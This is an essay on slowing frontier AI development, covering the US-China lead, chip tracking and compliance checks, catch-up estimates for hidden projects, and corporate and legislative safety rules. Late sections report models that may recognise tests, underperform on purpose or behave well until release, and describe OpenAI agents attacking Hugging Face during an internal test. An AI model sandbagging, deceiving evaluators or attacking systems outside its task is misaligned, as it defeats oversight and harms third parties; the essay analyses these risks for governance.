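The best American models are closed, meaning people can use them but can't download them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so the gap between the two is a rough measure of the American lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind an open-weight model is by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

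The lead looks longer on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones.

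The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The American lead is therefore likely longer than three months, although a Chinese developer could have an unreleased model too.

Estimates of the lead can also go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts that in May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important general tests. Amodei's estimate was about hacking, so this does not refute it, and Epoch's October figure is at the low end of the range. But a government that planned to use up a six-month lead could find that it had only three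 months.

### How much China borrows

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the strong model difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them, so one expensive query can be used many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

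Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

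Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such methods can make up for having only a tenth of a competitor's compute, roughly the position of many Chinese companies. It concludes that distillation may make a developer's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. The evidence is patchy, and the gains vary enormously between tests. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the areas they were trained on, and developers still need to do a lot of their own training by trial and error.

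Developers can also copy methods. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies had produced their own. Epoch doubts that copying closes the gap either, because the leading companies copy from their rivals too and keep advancing while a follower trains its next model.

Some recent evidence suggests that Chinese developers can advance with less distillation, or training on the answers of American models. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and two quiet months followed in China before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, presents the release as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. That claim was always too strong, and Moonshot credits its previous model's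 gains to its own designs. But the release does not show that distillation is unimportant, because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it had collected before the defences went up.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. This objection applies only weakly to some proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that the next round of safety rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, might cost about another 1%. It also says that most people who want a full pause want China to join. The objection is much stronger against a long American halt that China does not match.

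Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that even if the US slowed down alone, its lead would shrink less than people expect. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours limiting its pace. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to copy or steal. Lifland and colleagues put the present lead at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. That implies Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its current speed. They do not show how they arrived at the one-year estimate, and the true time could be shorter if distillation is only one factor in Chinese progress, as some people told Reuters.

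Their second argument is that American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost as soon as they have it. A company that slowed its research while hurrying to improve its security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. Lifland and colleagues add that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That would work only if American officials noticed in time, and published test scores would not reveal a secret project.

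An extra year for safety work would be useful, but it might not be enough. If the work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year would lower a 50% risk only to 45%. If it removed half, the risk would fall to 25%. Lifland and colleagues expect domestic limits to provide about a year at most, and they want an international agreement to follow.

Anthropic would try to lengthen the lead first. It argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hurt. The plan also partly undermines the argument that an American slowdown would slow China, because Chinese companies that could no longer learn from American models would lose less when American development stopped. Even so, a lead of one or two years would give the United States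 more time to spend on safety. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years because it is short of advanced chips, but is less sure about the longer run.

Carlsmith warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states if only the democracies regulate, or if an international slowdown gives authoritarian states time to catch up. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this, either because they consider extinction far worse or because they doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could control one, an authoritarian state could not use it to gain dominance, but few people can be certain that control is impossible.

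In the worked example, suppose this concern lowers the score A gives to B's world order from 0.5 to 0.3, and A still values a shared order halfway between B's and its own. For holding back to be worthwhile, A must now be 69% confident that B will hold back too, rather than 46%. A does better by rushing whatever B does only if the score falls below about 0.11, which means A sees living under B's order as almost as bad as extinction. A government that strongly fears its rival's victory can therefore still have good reason to slow down with it, but it needs much better evidence that the rival is slowing down.

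## Checking compliance, and how long a limit can hold

Most of the evidence that a rival is slowing down would have to come from its chips. AI development also needs data, ideas and skilled people, but data and ideas fit on a disk, and people can work almost anywhere. A large training run takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which fill buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so nearly every proposal for a strong limit works through compute.

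### Few suppliers, large sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in the supply chain. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the necessary high-bandwidth memory. A secret factory for such chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex. States that controlled these suppliers could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, and could stop production if the tracking failed.

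Limits usually apply to training a model rather than running it. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) explains that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would therefore have to watch even small clusters. Even if its owner deleted the model, they could not prove to a rival that no copy survived. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett wants limits in place before a dangerous model exists.

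The same inspections would serve both a slowdown and a halt. A government that only wanted large training runs to use certain safety methods would still need to know about the runs. Schemes that rely on legal liability or company reports can do without most of this inspection, but they offer much less assurance.

### Counting chips and finding them

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. New chips are easy to count because inspectors could record each one at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central registry in which owners would list their chips and where they keep them.

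Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. On Barnett's figures, a million chips would be enough for ten or more frontier training clusters if somebody could gather them. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources.

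Satellites can find the biggest sites. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A data centre equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and an installation equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small cluster.

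These results apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000-chip detection limit rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Chips could also report their own location. The Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling to China, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check where they are. The American chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry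 Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In November negotiators were considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill makes inspections only one of several options and asks only for "periodic" ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but this objection requires little. The bill has a larger gap for an international agreement, because it covers chips that go abroad and so would give China no information about the chips in American data centres.

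### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector inside a data centre still has to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that using several would protect against the failure of one.

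| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of what they ran | Some features are common, but their use for inspection has unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices record traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new hardware |
| Outside sensors | Power meters help estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat part of what the owner declared | Needs research and trusted computers |
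| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, but only as good as the staff's willingness to talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and familiar, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | In use, but third parties can't easily check the results |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers have made some progress since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity, but only where the operators cooperated. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) covers a harder case, in which 59 of the 93 training workloads were disguised as something else. Its method uses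 only readings that chips already produce, so it doesn't slow the chips down.

Power readings alone are less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used recordings of known workloads to test three rules for recognising training. All three labelled five kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97% of the recordings. Inspectors could use such readings to decide where to look, but a government that treated them as proof would make false accusations.

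Inspectors might instead check the owner's account of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would make a time-stamped fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre. If inspectors later asked, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprint. The design is schematic, and somebody would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

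States could enforce a limit without these inventions if they were willing to switch chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, but it would also end the income and services that the chips provide. Better verification would greatly reduce these losses and make governments more likely to accept a limit. Better verification would not help with military data centres that a government refuses to open.

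### How long before a small project catches up?

Dangerous projects need less compute as algorithms and training data improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, and Carlsmith uses this estimate to work out what the trend could mean for a pause.

Suppose the leading developer stops and a hidden project continues with 10% of its compute. The project has to make up a factor of ten. Three halvings give a factor of 8 and four give 16, so it needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A project with 1% has to make up a factor of 100, which takes 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. If the project has a share s of the leader's compute and the halving time is h, the time to catch up is

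h × log₂(1/s).

Ho and colleagues gave a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Ho's newer best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is much faster. It has the compute needed falling tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Fall in the compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
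|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months (slow end, 2024) | 47 months | 93 months |
| Halves every 8 months (central estimate, 2024) | 27 months | 53 months |
| Halves every 5 months (fast end, 2024) | 17 months | 33 months |
| Twofold a year (slow end, 2026) | 40 months | 80 months |
| Tenfold a year (best guess, 2026) | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fiftyfold a year (fast end, 2026) | 7 months | 14 months |
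| Best guess, with research at twice the speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Best guess, with research at half the speed | 24 months | 48 months |
| Best guess, with research at a quarter of the speed | 48 months | 96 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, at which the compute needed to reach a given capability would halve every two months. The estimates vary so much partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare.

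If a leader trained its last model on 100,000 chips, a project with 10,000 would be near the smallest that satellites reliably find. A project with 1,000 chips would look like an ordinary business, so the last column is the safer one for planning. A hidden project could also make up part of the gap by training for longer. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

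The table may be too pessimistic about projects trying to overtake the leader rather than match it. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured saving to better data, including material written by stronger models. A hidden project could distil the leader's existing models, but distillation alone would not take it past them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that advances at the frontier come mainly from more compute, while better methods mostly fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. It also finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another for the same result. A hidden project whose methods were a tenth as efficient as the leader's would need a further ten times as much compute.

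A limit also lasts longer if it stops the leader well short of a dangerous system. If such a system would take ten times the compute of the leader's last model, a project with 10% of the leader's compute has to make up a factor of 100 to build one. At Epoch's best guess, that would take 24 months, compared with 12 if the leader had stopped just short of a dangerous system.

### Faster and slower research

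AI that does research could shorten all these times. METR found that Anthropic's AI development had doubled in speed. If algorithmic progress did the same, a project with 1% of the leader's compute would catch up in a year, by Epoch's best guess.

Research could also keep accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could speed up its own development indefinitely with no more chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, and each chip would have to do more and more research. Recent trends comfortably meet the first condition but barely meet the second, with an estimated return of 1.07 where anything above 1 is enough. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. In that case, each halving of the compute needed to reach a given capability would take less time than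 the last. If the first halving took eight months and each later one took a fifth less time than the one before, a project with 1% of the leader's compute would catch up in 31 months, compared with 53 if every halving took eight months.

Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would badly hamper a hidden project. Adding automated researchers may also not speed up progress proportionally. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining their work could limit what even millions of them achieve.

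A pause might slow research, because many new methods save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer reached the same result with 6.3 times less compute in small experiments and 26 times less in experiments about 30 times larger. Growth in compute may therefore explain most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress, and freezing compute would remove much of it. This is the best reason to hope for the slower rows of the table. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to real models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

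Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. That seems right if a pause slows research or starts while AI is still far from dangerous. If neither is true and Epoch's best guess is right, even two years may be optimistic.

### Restricting research

A limit that has to last longer must also slow algorithmic progress. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Inspectors might get no warning of another advance like the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2,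 equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

A government can probably enforce a ban on AI research at home. Carlsmith notes that governments already prohibit some dangerous research on pathogens and chemical weapons, and thinks a serious effort would deter most people. Convincing a rival that the ban is being obeyed is much harder, because a small group thinking about algorithms needs no special factory or power supply. The treaty against biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme despite it. But AI research depends on compute for experiments, so chip inspections would catch some of it.

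Scher and colleagues would also monitor the people with the skills to contribute, who they estimate number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and use information from intelligence agencies. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

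Researchers could still move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. Watching researchers also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research, so inspectors would need to know what research people were giving to the most capable models.

Being highly confident that no secret project existed would probably require closely monitoring researchers' jobs, travel and communications, and eventually small computers. Carlsmith calls the necessary surveillance "extremely scary", much more so than the surveillance of chips. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, and they support research limits partly to avoid it.

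Without such checks, the race could continue in secret, because a government that expected its rivals to carry on with research would have a reason to do the same. Inspecting chips could make that government more confident about its rivals' large training runs but still leave it unsure about their research.

### What piles up during a pause

If chips and ideas accumulate while developers are barred from using them, the end of a pause could also bring a sudden jump in capability. This problem is called an overhang. Carlsmith lists it among the ways restraint could backfire, because society would have had no chance to adapt to the progress in between.

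The jump in AI training after a pause could be large. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through a two-year pause, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about sixfold. If methods also improved tenfold a year, a training run that used the same share of the chips would be equivalent to one with about 600 times the computing power of the last runs before the pause.

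Without a pause, progress could have gone further still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly improvement in methods, that growth would have made each of the largest runs after two years equivalent to 2,500 of the earlier ones. On these numbers, a pause makes progress more abrupt but does not make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The abruptness is still a drawback, since safety researchers would have less time at each new level of capability.

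The best reply is that a well-designed pause would also limit the build-up of chips and ideas. States that track chip production can cap it. They might also allow only chips designed to run models rather than train them, although engineers would need to make such chips much worse at training than they are now. Ideas would accumulate more slowly too, if researchers could not test them at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If chip production stopped and methods improved only twofold a year, the jump after two years would be fourfold instead of 600-fold.

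Governments could also lift the limit in stages, as in Carlsmith's series of gates, so that developers did not use all their accumulated chips and untested ideas at once. That helps only if the pause ends by agreement. A country that left the agreement early could use its chips immediately, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan might leave others little time to respond. If states scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose much of the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips and relying on inspection and enforcement, with states disrupting a defector's project as a last resort. States would have less time to stop the project if more chips and untested ideas had accumulated by then.

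## Letting development continue under safety rules

Safety rules let companies keep developing AI as long as each new model meets certain requirements. A government can enforce such rules on its own territory without the inspections that rival states would need to check each other's compliance, because it knows who the companies are, its courts can make them hand over documents, and it can fine them.

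Every such scheme must first define which models it covers, usually by how much compute was used to train them. It must then name the dangers developers have to test for, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Somebody has to review the results, somebody needs the power to stop a release if the results are bad, and companies that skip a step or lie about it must face a penalty. A gap in any of these parts can undo the rest. For example, even excellent tests achieve little if nobody has the power to act on the results.

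Safety rules come in roughly three levels of strictness. Under a voluntary policy, the company sets and applies its own rules. A disclosure law requires the company to publish its policy and report accidents, but still lets it decide what to release. An approval regime lets a regulator keep a model off the market.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's original policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release.

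The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, it would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old rule gave it a reason not to notice danger, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

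Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even so, a critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy keeps the safeguards already in place. The most demanding future safeguards, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and to produce a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy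 to a promise the company would not keep.

That is reasonable, but the timing shows how little a voluntary threshold can bind a company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models by then, and these cover part of what the explanation would have covered, but no outside body could have stopped the change.

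Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company made these decisions after it had given up its promise to slow down, and it could have reversed them just as freely.

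OpenAI's policy has loosened too. Until April 2025, the company said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The company tightened its security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

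Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises its policy for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators.

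### Laws that require disclosure

California's legislature first passed a strong bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on auditors and on the data centres that supplied the compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025.

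*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act. It finds that the strict American bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. The table lists the European duties for the most capable models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, if the developer's revenue is at least $500 million a year | Same as SB 53 | At least 10²⁵ FLOP, or any model the EU's AI Office designates |
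| Main duties | Publish a safety policy; assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Same as SB 53 | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report incidents; keep the model secure |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Optional in the Act; the voluntary code of practice requires it, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
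| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The American laws cover catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act describes companies' duties only broadly, so a voluntary code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it.

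Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties applied from August 2025. The European Commission could impose fines from August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a far smaller share for the largest.

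The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may cover only a few models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above it and about 15 were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS infers from these estimates that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. These counts are probably too low, since companies often keep their compute secret.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. Epoch's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶-operation model next year with 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 would not apply. Europe's AI Office can bring smaller models under its rules by designating them. California's legislators considered letting the state's attorney general propose such additions, but dropped the idea.

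A more basic weakness is that a company can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a poor safety policy and following it. Outside evaluators would make that harder. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required them, but legislators removed the requirement from both amid industry opposition. Illinois kept it in a 2026 law, SB 315. Disclosure still has some value because journalists, investors and later legislators can hold a company to what it publishes. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism.

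### Approval before release

Until 2026 Anthropic asked governments mainly for disclosure, because Amodei thought nobody knew what form the dangers would take and detailed rules would probably miss them. In June 2026 he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer true. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that spring, and he expected biological dangers to follow soon.

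Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a compute threshold to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to these four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

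Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes detailed rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators would read each developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, question the developer and publish their own assessment. A government agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

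The proposed rules are weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator certifies it, but under Anthropic's framework a company could release a model without waiting for a certificate. The agency would act only after finding a specified violation, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, it would have to sue the company to get any remedy. Anthropic offers these as options and says governments could begin with a lighter approach.

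Such limits protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but they leave it to the government to show that a model is dangerous. The safety case that Carlsmith favours would instead require the company to show that its model is safe.

OpenAI published a rival plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that most of what the plan would need to work does not exist yet.

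*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something stronger than either. Government examiners would supervise each leading developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The regulator would set minimum safety standards and could never let the public's margin of safety shrink from one review to the next. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development as well as release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

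The case for such rules rests partly on precedent, since governments already require safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. The FAA does not build airliners, but it can require evidence from manufacturers and hire its own experts to assess it. A government could therefore restrain AI companies without taking them over, and this would concentrate less power than a national project would.

Binding rules also deal with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Meeting a safety standard doesn't put a careful company at a disadvantage to its domestic rivals if they have to meet it too. By November Amodei was warning against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could endanger the public even if the others behaved well.

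Engineers can make a safety case for an aircraft because they know a great deal about why aircraft crash and have decades of accident records. Nobody can yet write a comparable safety case for a superintelligence. If Barnett and Scher are right that nobody will be able to do so soon, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and the approval requirement would in effect halt development. People who disagree about how hard alignment is could therefore support the same law, some expecting it to allow development and others expecting it to stop development.

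### What tests and release rules can miss

A test of what a model can do works only if the model tries to do well. A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly, or behave well until its makers had released it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. But the limits it lists for its analysis include the possibility that the models have more hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

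Even a good test may let a dangerous model through if companies submit enough of them. Suppose a test catches nine dangerous models in ten, and companies submit ten dangerous models over several years. If each miss is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A regulator could lower that chance by using several different kinds of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in training, but a deceptive model might pass several tests for the same reason.

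Many test results will also be inconclusive, as OpenAI's were for Astra. A model like that goes ahead if the government has to prove it dangerous, but waits if the company has to prove it safe. For the most capable models, who has the burden of proof may matter more than the quality of the tests.

Rules that apply only at release also miss any harm a model does before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late. Companies also use their newest models for AI research before selling them. Amodei's June proposal would have blocked only deployment. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). ARI's examiners would cover internal use too.

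Reporting rules can miss the same kind of event. In Anthropic's June framework, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The July attack caused neither, so under that framework OpenAI might not have had to report it, unless the agents' conduct fell under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts any loss of control. Its text is dated three days after OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

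But a better definition would not have helped with the timing. Anthropic's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident or learns facts that should make it suspect one. OpenAI's leaders took weeks to grasp what one of their own teams had seen in May. Outside assessors working inside the company might have raised the alarm sooner, and Amodei now wants the law to require them.

### Capture, favouritism and borders

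Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. AI regulation is vulnerable to it because the companies employ most of the experts, private evaluators may depend on their fees, and officials may hope to work for them later. CSIS found that the same handful of companies had advised legislators on all the rules it compared, though many of the same academics and campaigners had also advised them.

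Under the protections in Anthropic's framework, the government could rate evaluators, assign them to companies at random, pay them from a common fund and make them wait before taking a job with a developer. ARI would go further by permanently keeping government examiners in every area of risk, so that private firms never did all the checking.

The proposals above exempt developers below high thresholds of compute and revenue or spending. That would make it hard for large companies to use the rules to keep out small ones, as some people worry they would. But once methods had improved enough, a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply and still be exempt.

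A regulator captured by the companies it oversees could still be worse than none if its approval reassured the public or shielded companies from lawsuits. For that reason, Anthropic says compliance should give a company no immunity. Officials could also abuse their power by punishing a company they disliked. Published standards, equal treatment and quick appeals to a court would make both capture and unfair punishment harder.

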